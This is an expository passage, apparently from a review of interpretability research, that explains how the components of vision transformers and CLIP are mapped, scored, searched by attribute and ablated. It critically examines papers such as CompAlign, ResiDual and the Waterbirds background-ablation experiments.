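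$$L=\mathbb E\left[1-\cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\,z_{\text{CLIP}}\Big)\right]+\lambda\sum_i\lVert f_i^{\top}f_i-I\rVert_F .$$

The first term is the average cosine distance between the summed contributions and CLIP's embedding. The second measures how far each map is from orthogonal, using the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries). The researchers set its weight $\lambda$ to 1/768. Fixing $k$ at 1 doesn't increase the first term, because scaling all the maps by the same factor doesn't change the cosine. Training requires only images, without labels or captions.

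Balasubramanian and colleagues used DeiT to test whether the maps preserve what a component does. DeiT is a trained classifier, so it has a vector in its own space for each of the thousand ImageNet categories. They ran TextSpan on these vectors to find the ten categories that best describe each component, without using CLIP. They then mapped the components into CLIP's space, ran TextSpan on CLIP's embeddings of the category names, and counted how many of the ten categories matched exactly.

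| Method | Match rate | Cosine distance to CLIP's embedding |
|---|---|---|
| One map shared by all components | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Separate maps, no orthogonality term | 0.155 | 0.18 |
| CompAlign | 0.185 | 0.17 |

A match rate of 0.185 means fewer than two categories in ten agree. Two random lists of ten from a thousand categories would have a match rate of about 0.01, so the maps preserve some information but change much of it. Most of the improvement over a single map comes from giving each component its own map, and the orthogonality term adds only 0.03.

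Exact matches are a strict test, since TextSpan picks categories one after another and an early difference affects the rest of the list. In one example, DeiT's own vectors give a component the descriptions "wardrobe", "medicine cabinet", "library" and other things found indoors. CompAlign's list shares "bathtub", "dining table" and "shoji screen" with the original and adds "filing cabinet" and "bookstore", which are similar. But it also contains "red wolf" and "Norwich Terrier", so someone who labelled the component from this list might well conclude that it mixes furniture with dogs. Such errors may affect a score for a broad attribute less than a list of ten categories, though the match rates do not test this.

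### Scoring a component for animals

The score takes a short list of an attribute's values as input. For animals, Balasubramanian and colleagues used "camel", "elephant", "giraffe", "cat", "dog", "zebra" and "cheetah". They score each component as follows.

1. Embed the seven words with CLIP's text encoder.
2. Orthogonalise the seven vectors, which means replacing them with seven directions $b_1,\dots,b_7$ that are at right angles to each other and span the same subspace.
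3. For every image in ImageNet's validation set, take the inner product of the component's mapped contribution with each direction.
4. Do the same with the sum of all the mapped contributions, which stands for the model's whole output.
5. For each direction, compute the correlation across images between the component's values and the whole output's values.
6. Average the seven correlations.

For an attribute $p$ with $k$ directions, the score of component $i$ is therefore

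$$s_{i,p}=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\operatorname{corr}_I\Big(\big\langle b_j,\,f_i(c_i(I))\big\rangle,\ \big\langle b_j,\,\textstyle\sum_m f_m(c_m(I))\big\rangle\Big),$$

where $\operatorname{corr}_I$ is the ordinary correlation coefficient over the images $I$.

Step 2 orthogonalises the word embeddings so that anything they share is counted only once. The embeddings of "camel" and "giraffe", for example, presumably have much in common. With the usual procedure, Gram–Schmidt, the first word keeps its whole embedding and each later word keeps only the part that the earlier ones don't cover. The seventh direction is then only part of the "cheetah" embedding, and the score can depend somewhat on the order of the words.

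An invented example with four images and one direction shows what the correlation measures.

| Image | Whole output | Component A | Component B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Dog | 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Car | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Beach | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Correlation with whole output | | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Component A rises and falls exactly with the whole output, so its correlation is 1 even though its values are much smaller. Component B gives the car as high a value as the zebra, and its correlation is only 0.30. Since correlation doesn't depend on size, a component that adds very little to the embedding can get a top score. Size still matters in the search, where larger contributions dominate the sum. Correlation also doesn't depend on a component's average output, so adding the same animal-like vector to every image doesn't raise a component's score.

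The score measures agreement with the model's whole output along the animal directions, and doesn't directly measure whether the picture contains an animal. Zebras usually appear with stripes and grassland, and CLIP's embedding of "zebra" may match those too, so a component that responds to stripes could score fairly well for animals.

The choice of words matters for the same reason. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe their word lists as arbitrary. The colour list has six values, each followed by the word "color", and the shape list has only four: "triangular shape", "rectangular shape", "circular shape" and "octagon". These four phrases might not reveal a component that distinguishes long, thin things from compact ones, even though that is a difference in shape.

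### Searching by text

A text search for forests starts with the $k$ components that score highest for location. It adds up their mapped contributions and ranks the images by the cosine similarity between this sum and CLIP's embedding of "forest". This allows a form of text search with DeiT, which was trained without text.

Balasubramanian and colleagues show this for "forest" and "beach" in DeiT. They sorted the components by location score, grouped them in threes, and displayed the top three images for each group. The images become less relevant as the scores fall, as they should if the score is useful. But a large share of the groups still return suitable images, so location in DeiT does not depend on just two or three heads.

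The text search compares the chosen components' output with CLIP's embedding of a word such as "forest". It doesn't much matter if those components also respond to animals, because most of the output unrelated to forests has little effect on the similarity score. When the search starts from a photograph, every attribute the components encode affects the comparison, so they need to respond strongly to the chosen attribute and little to others.

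### Searching by image with the gap rule

For image search, Balasubramanian and colleagues compare each component's score for the chosen attribute $p$ with its scores for all the other attributes in a set $P$. The component's gap is the smallest of these differences:

$$g_{i,p}=\min_{p'\in P,\ p'\neq p}\left(s_{i,p}-s_{i,p'}\right).$$

They sort the components by this gap and keep the $k$ with the largest values. Suppose a user wants a colour search, and five components have these invented scores:

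| Component | Colour | Animal | Location | Smallest gap for colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| E | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.70 | −0.10 |

The best three components are A, E and B by colour score alone, and B, D and C by the gap. Component A has the highest colour score but follows animals almost as closely, so using it in a search from the black dog would return more dogs. Component E follows location better than colour, so its gap is negative. D has the lowest colour score of the five but ranks second by the gap because it scores close to zero for the other scored attributes. Whether D helps depends on the rest of its output, which may be noise or an attribute that nobody scored.

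The result also depends on which attributes are in the set. If the researchers added pattern, and B scored 0.50 for it, B's gap would fall from 0.30 to 0.05. Closely related attributes such as texture, pattern and fabric reduce each other's gaps, since a component that responds to surfaces is likely to score high for all three. An attribute missing from the set has no effect on the gap. None of the eight word lists covers lighting or viewpoint, so a component could vary strongly with either and still have a large gap for colour.

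*DeAR* (2026), a paper on adapting vision-language models to new tasks, measures specialisation in CLIP's heads differently. It sorts the phrases that describe a head into five attributes (colour, shape, texture, object and location) and computes the entropy of their shares, which is lowest when all the phrases belong to one attribute and highest when they are spread evenly. Heads with high entropy count as generalists and those with intermediate values as mixed. Each head gets the same grade whatever attribute the user is searching for, unlike the gap, which is specific to an attribute. Because *DeAR*'s measure starts from phrases, it also has the weakness of short text lists, which can miss an attribute spread over many directions.

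Once the components are selected, the search sums their original contributions, without mapping them into CLIP's space, and compares images by the cosine similarity of these sums. The value of $k$ is about 3 for most of the models and about 9 for Swin and MaxViT.

Adding components together can reduce leakage. Recall the colour head that also encoded object identity with size 2, for which the white dog outscored the black car by 4 to 1. Suppose one adds two more heads that encode colour with size 1 in the same direction, and for these three pictures encode nothing else. The sums, again with one coordinate each for dog, car, black and white, are

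$$\text{black dog}=(2,0,3,0),\quad \text{white dog}=(2,0,0,3),\quad \text{black car}=(0,2,3,0).$$

Against the black dog, the white dog still scores $2\times2=4$, but the black car now scores $3\times3=9$ and ranks first, because the colour parts add up across the heads while the identity part stays the same. If all three heads encoded identity with size 2 in the same direction, the identity part would grow to 6 and the scores would be 36 and 9, the same ratio as with one head. A group therefore helps when its members share the chosen attribute and differ in what else they encode. The gap rule does not select for this directly, because it scores each component separately.

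In the published examples, the results change with the attribute. For a handbag with a leopard print, the pattern components retrieve leopards, while the fabric components retrieve other bags of similar glossy material. For a ball with a spiral, one set of components retrieves other spirals and another retrieves things of the same shape. The leopard result is more convincing because a leopard and a handbag have little in common apart from the spots, and a search with the whole embedding would probably favour bags.

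### How well the scores agree with CLIP

To check the scores, Balasubramanian and colleagues built a reference ranking of the components. For a value such as "beach", they measured how similar each image is to the text, first using one component's mapped contribution and then using CLIP's own image embedding. The correlation between the two similarities over all images shows how well that component alone reproduces CLIP's similarities for "beach". They averaged these correlations over an attribute's values to get the component's reference score.

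They then compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

| Attribute | DeiT | DINO | DINOv2 | Swin | MaxViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.818 | 0.833 | 0.857 | 0.912 | 0.901 |
| Animal | 0.774 | 0.781 | 0.875 | 0.904 | 0.911 |
| Colour | 0.679 | 0.663 | 0.751 | 0.795 | 0.872 |
| Person | 0.596 | 0.742 | 0.714 | 0.780 | 0.828 |
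| Shape | 0.764 | 0.706 | 0.510 | 0.739 | 0.797 |
| Pattern | 0.597 | 0.680 | 0.597 | 0.760 | 0.803 |
| Texture | 0.563 | 0.657 | 0.614 | 0.720 | 0.832 |

Animal and location have the two highest correlations in every model. The correlation for animal ranges from 0.774 in DeiT to 0.911 in MaxViT. Texture is lowest in three models and shape in the other two. The lowest value overall is 0.510, for shape in DINOv2. One likely reason is that ImageNet contains many animals and a wide range of settings, so CLIP's match with "zebra" or "beach" varies a lot from image to image. Its match with "octagon" probably varies less, and in less meaningful ways, which would make both rankings noisier.

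The agreement is high, but the reference is not independent of the score. The score correlates a component with the sum of the mapped contributions, which CompAlign trained to match CLIP's embedding. The reference correlates the same component with CLIP's embedding itself, using the same words. Where the alignment is good, the two procedures compare nearly the same quantities, so they should produce similar rankings. The high correlations show that projecting on a subspace gives about the same order as testing the words one by one, but not that a component with a high colour score follows colour as a person would label it. For example, if CLIP's match with "desert" goes up whenever a camel is in the picture, a component that responds to camels will receive a high location score from both procedures.

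CompAlign also trained its maps on ImageNet's validation images, the same images used for scoring and search. DeiT alone needs 66 maps, each with hundreds of thousands of parameters, so the maps may fit these images better than they would fit new images. Training lasted at most one pass through the images, which limits the problem, but scoring on a separate set would have been a simple safeguard.

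The gap rule instead compares one component's scores for several attributes. Balasubramanian and colleagues also tested how well this ordering of attributes agrees with the reference, and the agreement is lower in four of the five models. Averaged over components, it is 0.531 for DeiT, 0.714 for DINO, 0.716 for DINOv2, 0.628 for Swin and 0.681 for MaxViT. In Swin, the score agrees well with the reference on which components are best for location (0.912) but less well on whether a given component follows location more than colour. Scores for different attributes may not be fully comparable, since one is an average over four shape phrases and another is an average over seven animals. Image search depends on this comparison, so the evidence for the score is weaker for image search than for text search.

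### What the image searches establish

The evidence for the image searches consists of examples, with no retrieval score. Balasubramanian and colleagues chose the number of components $k$ separately for each query image, aiming for a value large enough that the results resembled the query but small enough that the resemblance did not extend to every respect. Someone who tries several values of $k$ and keeps the one with the best-looking neighbours will get better examples than a user who has to fix $k$ in advance. The paper also doesn't compare the selected groups with random groups of the same size, so its examples are open to the same doubt as the single-head searches in CLIP.

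Despite these doubts, a clear strength of the searches is that they use CompAlign's maps only to choose the components. The images are then compared in the model's own space, without CLIP or text. If the alignment had produced the specialisation, the handbag's pattern components should not retrieve leopards once the maps are gone. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that the models themselves contain components that specialise in certain properties, though not exclusively. The examples support this, but without a retrieval score they give little idea of how common such components are or how much leakage remains. An ablation test does provide numerical results. When the ten components chosen by the gap rule for location were removed, all six models classified birds on misleading backgrounds more accurately.

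RepDecompose can also split a component's contribution by token, and scoring each token's share against a text gives a heat map over the image. Balasubramanian and colleagues used such maps from DeiT to outline objects from ImageNet categories. They classified 77.2% of pixels correctly, compared with 73.1% for an existing method designed for transformers and 65.3% for GradCAM, a widely used technique for showing which regions influence a classifier. This is good evidence that the mapped contributions retain information about which objects are where. It is weaker evidence for attributes such as colour or pattern, because the test used object categories. The method also splits contributions by the tokens that enter a component, and by the last layers each token has already gathered information from other parts of the image.

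### Attributes spread over many components

Balasubramanian and colleagues consistently found several components that encode the same attribute, especially in the models trained on ImageNet. This fits their ablation results, in which those models lost accuracy gradually as they ablated successive layers. Removing the last four layers of MaxViT had hardly any effect. In Swin and MaxViT, they found that no single component responds strongly to any attribute, but several together encode it well. Searching with one head would therefore work poorly in these models, even if the head were labelled accurately.

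The difference between group sizes of 3 and 9 comes partly from how finely each model is divided into components. The groups are much closer in size as a share of each model's components, since three components are 4.6% of DeiT's 65, while nine are 6.7% of Swin's 134 and 5.8% of MaxViT's 156.

Some of the apparent spread could also come from the images. ImageNet's categories are tied to places, with snorkels appearing in the sea and many mushrooms in forests. A component that recognises snorkels will agree with the whole output along the "sea" direction, which raises its score for location even if it would not respond to an empty sea. Separating the two explanations would require images in which objects and places vary independently.

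Searching by an attribute is harder when its components also encode other attributes than when it is merely spread over many components. If colour is spread over nine components that encode little else, adding up their contributions recovers it. But if every component that encodes colour also encodes object identity, choosing whole components can't separate the two, and the gap rule can only pick the least mixed components. Colour might still be separable within each component if it lay along its own directions. Balasubramanian and colleagues could not tell whether particular directions or subspaces within a component's contribution correspond to particular properties, and they leave this as an open question.

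## Principal components inside heads and how stable their roles are

*ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) uses principal component analysis to study the directions inside individual heads. This method finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Each of these directions, called principal components, explains some share of the total variance.

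### How many directions a head uses

Basile and colleagues recorded the output of every head for 80,000 ImageNet photographs in five models the size of ViT-Large. Three of them (OpenAI's CLIP, OpenCLIP and BLIP) learned from images with text, and the other two (a standard ViT and DINOv2) learned without text. The first principal component explains about half of the variance in a head's output in the early layers, but only about a tenth in the late layers.

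Basile and colleagues also estimated the intrinsic dimension of each head's output, which is how many numbers are needed to describe it. Principal components can overstate this. For example, one number (the angle) locates a point on a circle, but principal components need two because the circle curves through two dimensions. They therefore used two estimates. The linear one counts the principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance. The other, TwoNN, uses the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours, so it can account for curvature.

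The TwoNN estimate rises through the first half of each model and then falls towards the last layers, while the linear estimate keeps growing. The outputs of a late head therefore lie on a curved surface that bends through many directions, although fairly few numbers would locate a point on it.

This affects a search with a whole head. Let $d(I)$ be the head's output for image $I$ minus its average output, and let $a_j(I)$ be the coordinate of $d(I)$ along component $j$. Then

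$$\langle d(I),d(I')\rangle=\sum_j a_j(I)\,a_j(I').$$

Components with a larger variance influence this sum more. In a typical late head, about nine tenths of the variance lies outside the first component, so even if that component follows colour perfectly, the ranking can depend mostly on something else.

A head that encodes only one attribute can also have a first component that explains little of the variance. For example, a head might encode only colour, with ten equally common colours, each in its own direction and with the same size. Subtracting the average leaves nine components with equal variance, so the first explains one ninth of the total, or 11%. Basile and colleagues found about this share in late layers. To distinguish a head that encodes many values of one attribute from a head that mixes attributes, we need to know what the components encode.

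### What the directions encode

Basile and colleagues compared two descriptions of each head in the last four layers of OpenCLIP-L. TextSpan chose five sentences from a pool to describe the whole head, and a related matching-pursuit algorithm chose five from the same pool to describe the first component alone. In one head of layer 22, the two lists are almost the same. Their similarity is nearly five standard deviations from the average similarity between TextSpan's choices and the whole pool. In head 8 of layer 20, the lists share a broad theme but otherwise differ substantially. Basile and colleagues conclude that the first component captures nearly all of the role in some heads, while in others the role appears to be spread over several components. Searching with the first component alone would therefore miss part of the role in some heads.

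Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, found directions in the same kind of model without using any images. They applied singular value decomposition to the matrix $W_{VO}$ that determines what a head adds to the class token:

$$W_{VO}=U\Sigma V^{\top}.$$

Each column of $V$ is a direction in which the head can write, the matching column of $U$ is the input direction it reads from, and the matching number in $\Sigma$ is the strength of the connection. A head in this model has 64 such pairs. The pairs come from the weights, so they don't depend on which images a researcher chooses. But they also don't show how much the head's output varies along each direction in practice, which depends on the images and on where the head attends.

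Gentile and colleagues described each direction as a weighted sum of a few phrases. For the strongest direction in L22.H7, the phrases include "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". For the strongest direction in L23.H8, they describe several kinds of red. The algorithm tends to select phrases that resemble those it has already chosen, so some of the coherence in these lists comes from the method. To check the descriptions, Gentile and colleagues searched CC12M, a large collection of captioned images, for the images that best matched a single direction, and found that these images fitted the phrases well.

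In these two examples, a direction corresponds to one value of an attribute, such as red or winter, rather than to the whole attribute. A user who wants red things could rank images by the red direction. But a search that compares any two images by colour also needs the directions for other colours, since a blue car and a green car may both score near zero for red. Such a search would have to keep a group of directions, from one head or several, and leave out those that encode something else.

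Editing single directions does have an advantage over removing whole heads in classification. On bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, Gentile and colleagues removed the directions whose phrases were about backgrounds. Accuracy on the hardest group of images was 70.6%, compared with 68.0% when they removed whole heads chosen with TextSpan.

### Whether a head keeps its role on new images

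Most of the head labels so far come from ImageNet photographs. A user may want to search satellite images or drawings, where a head labelled "colours" might respond to something different. Basile and colleagues tested for this with 14 datasets. ImageNet was the reference, and the others included textures, scenes, traffic signs, satellite images, handwritten digits and images made of random pixels.

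For each head, they computed the principal components on ImageNet and again on another dataset, and then matched the two sets. The procedure picks the pair of components with the highest cosine, sets both aside, picks the best pair among the rest, and so on. Suppose the $r$-th pair consists of components $u$ and $v$ with weights $w_u$ and $w_v$, such as their singular values, which measure how much the outputs vary along them. The pair contributes $s_r=(u^\top v)\,w_u w_v$, and the overall similarity is

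$$\mathrm{sim}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_r s_r^2}{\sum_r (w_{1,r}\,w_{2,r})^2}},$$

where $w_{1,r}$ and $w_{2,r}$ are the weights of each dataset in decreasing order. The similarity is 1 if the components and the order of their weights are the same in both datasets. The two datasets need not have any images in common, or even be the same size.

A low similarity value can mean either that a head's directions changed between datasets or that only their weights did. For example, a hypothetical head might have a colour direction of weight 3 and a texture direction of weight 1 on ImageNet, and the same two directions on a new dataset but with weights 1 and 3. Each pair then contributes 3, and the similarity is $\sqrt{18/82}\approx0.47$. The colour direction still means colour, but the new images vary less in colour.

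Heads in the first layers have almost identical components on every dataset. Similarity falls with depth, and in the last layers only a few heads stand out for each dataset. The ranking of the datasets by similarity to ImageNet is nearly the same across models, and the datasets' average similarities have a mean correlation of 0.97 between models.

Basile and colleagues looked more closely at three late heads in OpenCLIP-L:

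- L22.H7, the seasons head, stands out on several datasets with outdoor scenery, most of all on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images.
- L22.H11, which they describe as specialised in shades of grey, has very different components on ImageNet and on a set of greyscale drawings of the same categories. This is the head that Gandelsman and colleagues labelled "colours".
- L23.H10, the numbers head, is highly active on both MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Gandelsman and colleagues labelled it "counting".

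The numbers head gives the best evidence of a stable role, because it responds to both handwritten digits and house numbers, which look quite different. Head 1 of the same layer also responds to both digit datasets, but it responds to the random-pixel control images too, so its response isn't specific to numbers. The result for L23.H10 also supports the earlier doubt about whether "counting" is the right label.

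Low similarity is expected for the greyscale head if it kept its role, because drawings without colour give a colour head little to respond to, and other kinds of variation dominate its output. A search by that head would probably rank the drawings by those other variations, so a head can keep its role and still be useless for a particular collection.

The seasons head responds strongly to satellite images, but the measure doesn't show whether the head separates winter from summer or only green land from brown. Checking this would require satellite images labelled by season.

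Two later results support the idea that roles are fairly stable. Gentile and colleagues used the same similarity measure to compare CLIP's heads before and after further training on flowers, pets or birds, and found that the singular vectors changed very little. *Head Pursuit* (2025), by Basile, Maiorca and three co-authors, found that in a text-generating vision-language model, datasets with related content share more of their specialised heads. For example, three visually different datasets that contain numerical symbols share some heads.

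### Keeping only one head in twenty

If late heads are specialised, a few of them might be enough for a given task. Basile and colleagues tested this by keeping 5% of the heads (about 19 of the 384 in OpenCLIP-L) and setting everything else to zero, including the MLPs. They then used the sum of the remaining heads' outputs for zero-shot classification.

Basile and colleagues chose the heads by three rules. The unsupervised rule selects the heads whose output correlates best with the full embedding. The task-conditioned rule applies the component score of Balasubramanian and colleagues and measures the correlation only within the subspace of the category names. The supervised rule selects the heads that are most accurate when each is tested alone on labelled images. For comparison, Basile and colleagues averaged the results of ten random selections of the same size, and ran the model with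 all its heads but nothing else. As an approximate upper limit, they trained one weight per head on labelled images.

The table gives the accuracy of OpenCLIP-L, as the share of images classified correctly.

| Dataset | Task-conditioned 5% | Random 5% | Full model | Trained weight per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
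| Cars | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| DTD (textures) | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| RESISC45 (aerial images) | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
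| Average | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

On average, 19 well-chosen heads are slightly more accurate than the whole model, but all of the gain comes from the two digit datasets. Accuracy rises from 0.54 to 0.84 on MNIST and from 0.41 to 0.57 on SVHN, while it stays level on two datasets and falls on six. Without the digit datasets, the average is 0.73 for the selected heads and 0.75 for the full model. Keeping that much accuracy with one head in twenty is still impressive.

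The unsupervised rule, which uses no information about the task, averages 0.71, while the supervised and task-conditioned rules both average 0.73. Conditioning on the task again helps only with the digits, raising MNIST from 0.74 to 0.84 and SVHN from 0.48 to 0.57. So for most of these datasets, the test mainly identifies heads that are useful in general, and only the digits give clear evidence that selecting heads for a particular attribute matters. BLIP-L shows a similar pattern, with averages of 0.58, 0.60 and 0.61 for the three rules and 0.59 for the full model.

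The random control is also fairly easy to beat. If the 19 random heads come from all 24 layers, only about three will be in the last four layers, which earlier ablations found contribute most of the embedding directly. Any rule that favours late heads would do better than this control. *Head Pursuit* used a stricter control, drawing its random heads from the same layers as the selected ones.

Setting a component's output to zero also removes its average output, which mean ablation would keep. This average adds the same amount to a category's score for every image, so it can give some categories a constant advantage. Part of the gain on MNIST could come from removing this bias rather than from removing irrelevant variation.

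### Reweighting the components inside each head

Basile and colleagues then adjusted the directions inside each head with a method they call ResiDual. Let $c$ be a head's output for one image, $\mu$ its average on ImageNet, and $\Phi$ a matrix whose rows are the head's principal components on ImageNet. The new output is

$$\hat c=\Phi^{\top}\,\mathrm{diag}(\lambda)\,\Phi\,(c-\mu).$$

Read from right to left, the formula subtracts the average, computes the coordinate along each component, multiplies each coordinate by its own weight $\lambda_j$, and converts the result back into a vector. A weight of 1 leaves a component unchanged, and a weight of 0 removes it. Training changes only these weights, using labelled images and fixed text embeddings of the categories. The original paper uses the inverse of $\Phi$ instead of its transpose. Maiorca's doctoral thesis, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural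 Manifolds* (2026), corrects this, because the inverse exists only if all the components are kept.

The main comparison is with a linear map on the final embedding, which can rescale and mix its 768 entries freely but can't treat heads differently. The table compares the methods on OpenCLIP-L over the same ten datasets.

| What training adjusts | Trained numbers | Average accuracy | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
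| Nothing (full model) | 0 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| One weight per head | 384 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Principal components of the final embedding | 768 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Leading components of every head | 13,200 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| All components of heads and MLPs | 43,000 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Linear map on the final embedding | 590,000 | 0.91 | 0.75 |

Weighting the components inside heads gives higher accuracy than giving each head a single weight, with 0.91 against 0.84 on average and 0.92 against 0.75 on GTSRB. A whole head is too coarse a unit for some of these tasks. The comparison isn't quite even, because the finer method trains far more parameters, but gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

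"Leading components" here means enough components to explain 90% of each head's variance. The 13,200 weights spread over 384 heads come to about 34 per head, out of a possible 64, so it takes roughly half of a head's directions to explain that much of its variance. A head's output therefore can't generally be reduced to two or three directions.

In OpenCLIP-L, the linear map and the full version of ResiDual differ by at most 0.02 on nine of the ten datasets. On the tenth, SVHN, ResiDual scores 0.86 and the linear map scores 0.75. ResiDual also leads on SVHN in the other two models, by 0.09 in CLIP-L and 0.16 in BLIP-L. Basile and colleagues suggest that the final embedding lacks features the task needs, although the separate heads still have them.

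Adding the heads' outputs together can lose information. Suppose one head adds $x$ along some direction, depending on the digit, and another head adds $y$ along the same direction, depending on the background. The final embedding contains only $x+y$. If nothing else in the embedding reveals $x$ or $y$, no operation on it can recover the digit, but someone with access to the separate heads can delete $y$. The SVHN result is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because a non-linear classifier might still find the digits in the final embedding. For the other nine datasets, a linear map on the final embedding is about as accurate as separating the heads.

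### From classification to image search

All the accuracy results above come from classification, and Basile and colleagues report no retrieval scores. Leakage affects classification and text search less than it affects a search that compares two images, because variation unrelated to the category names hardly changes the scores. For example, if the 19 heads that recognise handwritten digits also encode stroke thickness, classification accuracy could stay at 0.84 while a search from a thick 3 returned thick 8s.

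The reweighting could nevertheless be used for search. For a single head, the inner product of two reweighted outputs is

$$\langle \hat c(I),\hat c(I')\rangle=\sum_j \lambda_j^2\,a_j(I)\,a_j(I').$$

The earlier invented colour head also encoded object identity with size 2, so compared with the black dog, the white dog scored 4 and the black car 1. If colour and identity lie in separate components, a weight of 0.25 on identity reduces its size to 0.5. The white dog then scores 0.25, while the black car still scores 1 and ranks first. The user would need images with colour labels to train the weights, and ideally a training objective that penalises leakage, since training only for classification does little to suppress variation that doesn't affect the category scores.

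This works only if the attributes lie in separate components, which principal component analysis doesn't ensure because it finds directions by variance, without regard to meaning. If colour and identity each vary along one direction, by equal amounts, the analysis may return two diagonal directions that each mix the two equally. Attributes that occur together in the images cause the same problem. In a collection where most of the white animals are polar bears, "white" and "polar bear" will tend to share a component. Changing the weight of a mixed component strengthens or weakens both attributes. Separating them would require directions chosen using labels, or images in which colour and animal category vary independently.

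## Removing heads to test what they encode

If a head encodes where a photograph was taken, removing it should lower accuracy on tasks that need the location, such as guessing the country, and raise accuracy on tasks where the location is misleading. Accuracy on tasks that don't depend on location should hardly change.

Example searches can't establish what a head encodes, because the images they return may share more than one attribute. They also don't show how much the head matters to the model. Searching with one head doesn't account for the size of that head's output relative to the rest of the embedding, so a head that contributes almost nothing can still return convincing neighbours.

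### Birds on the wrong background

Testing whether removing location helps requires images in which the location varies independently of the thing to recognise. This is rare in ordinary photographs, since most pictures of ducks also contain water. In 2019 Sagawa and colleagues published such a dataset, Waterbirds, which they made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and a model that relies on the background will get many of them wrong.

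Each kind of bird appears on each kind of background, which makes four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group the model classifies worst, and it can reveal a reliance on backgrounds that overall accuracy hides. Gandelsman and colleagues found that ViT-L classified 73.1% of all images correctly but only 47.7% of the landbirds on water, slightly worse than guessing.

They then mean-ablated the direct contributions of every head they had labelled by hand as encoding location or geo-location. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly before and after the ablation. The last row is the random control, the best of five ablations of ten heads.

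| Group | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 86.1 → 80.5 | 93.1 → 92.1 | 69.8 → 62.3 |
| Waterbirds on land | 63.5 → 81.6 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 37.2 → 43.3 |
| Landbirds on water | 45.6 → 57.5 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 71.0 → 87.9 |
| Landbirds on land | 96.1 → 94.3 | 94.8 → 94.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 |
| Worst group | 45.6 → 57.5 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 37.2 → 43.3 |
| Worst group, best random ablation | 52.3 | 57.7 | 37.0 |

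In ViT-L, worst-group accuracy rises by 25.2 points, while accuracy on matching backgrounds changes by a point or less. The model is much less misled by the background and recognises the birds about as well as before.

However, removing ten random heads as a control raised ViT-L's worst-group accuracy by a surprising 10 points, so only the remaining 15.2 points are evidence for the choice of heads. Part of the control's gain comes from taking the best of five random draws. Some of the random heads may also have encoded location, since the lists for many late heads include places.

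Worst-group accuracy can also improve for reasons unrelated to backgrounds. If an ablation merely makes ViT-L more likely to answer "landbird", accuracy rises for landbirds on water. Accuracy for waterbirds on land can then fall from 66.2% to below 60% before they become the worst group. Gandelsman and colleagues don't state how many location heads they removed, so the control may have removed a different number.

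The ablation roughly halves the influence of the background in all three models, even though ViT-H gains only 6.1 points. This influence can be measured from the four groups as the average accuracy on matching backgrounds minus the average on mismatched ones. The difference falls from 37 to 18 points in both ViT-B and ViT-L, and from 29 to 15 in ViT-H.

ViT-H classifies too many birds as landbirds, which keeps its accuracy on the worst group low. Even on water backgrounds, it correctly classifies only 69.8% of waterbirds before the ablation and 62.3% after it. Removing location heads can't correct this error. There are no group-by-group figures for the random ablations, so we can't tell how much they would have reduced the same difference.

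Balasubramanian and colleagues repeated the test on six models. They regenerated the dataset without background photographs that contained birds, because birds in the background make the correct answer unclear. In each model, they used the gap rule to choose ten components that scored high for location but not for birds, then mean-ablated them. The last column of the table shows the same difference between matching and mismatched backgrounds, in percentage points.

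| Model | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Influence of background |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B) | 50.7 → 74.4 | 41 → 9 |
| DeiT | 73.3 → 81.5 | 23 → 13 |
| DINO | 80.0 → 91.1 | 17 → 2 |
| DINOv2 | 96.7 → 97.8 | 3 → 1 |
| Swin | 83.4 → 87.1 | 13 → 9 |
| MaxViT | 77.7 → 81.4 | 18 → 13 |

CLIP gains 23.7 points, about twice as much as the ViT-B model of Gandelsman and colleagues. The two figures come from different versions of the dataset, and Balasubramanian and colleagues could choose MLPs as well as heads, so the comparison doesn't prove that scoring finds better components than labelling by hand. DINOv2 had little room to improve. The background's influence falls by the smallest proportion in Swin and MaxViT, where ten components are a small share of the total and location is spread over many components.

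Balasubramanian and colleagues report no random control, which matters because random ablation gained 10 points in ViT-L. The pattern across the groups partly makes up for this. In CLIP, both mismatched groups improve by more than 20 points, while waterbirds on water fall from 92.0% to 81.4% and landbirds on land from 94.8% to 85.7%. A shift towards one answer couldn't produce this, because it would help one kind of bird on both backgrounds and hurt the other on both. This pattern would be expected if the ablated components had encoded the background, which helps the model when it matches the bird.

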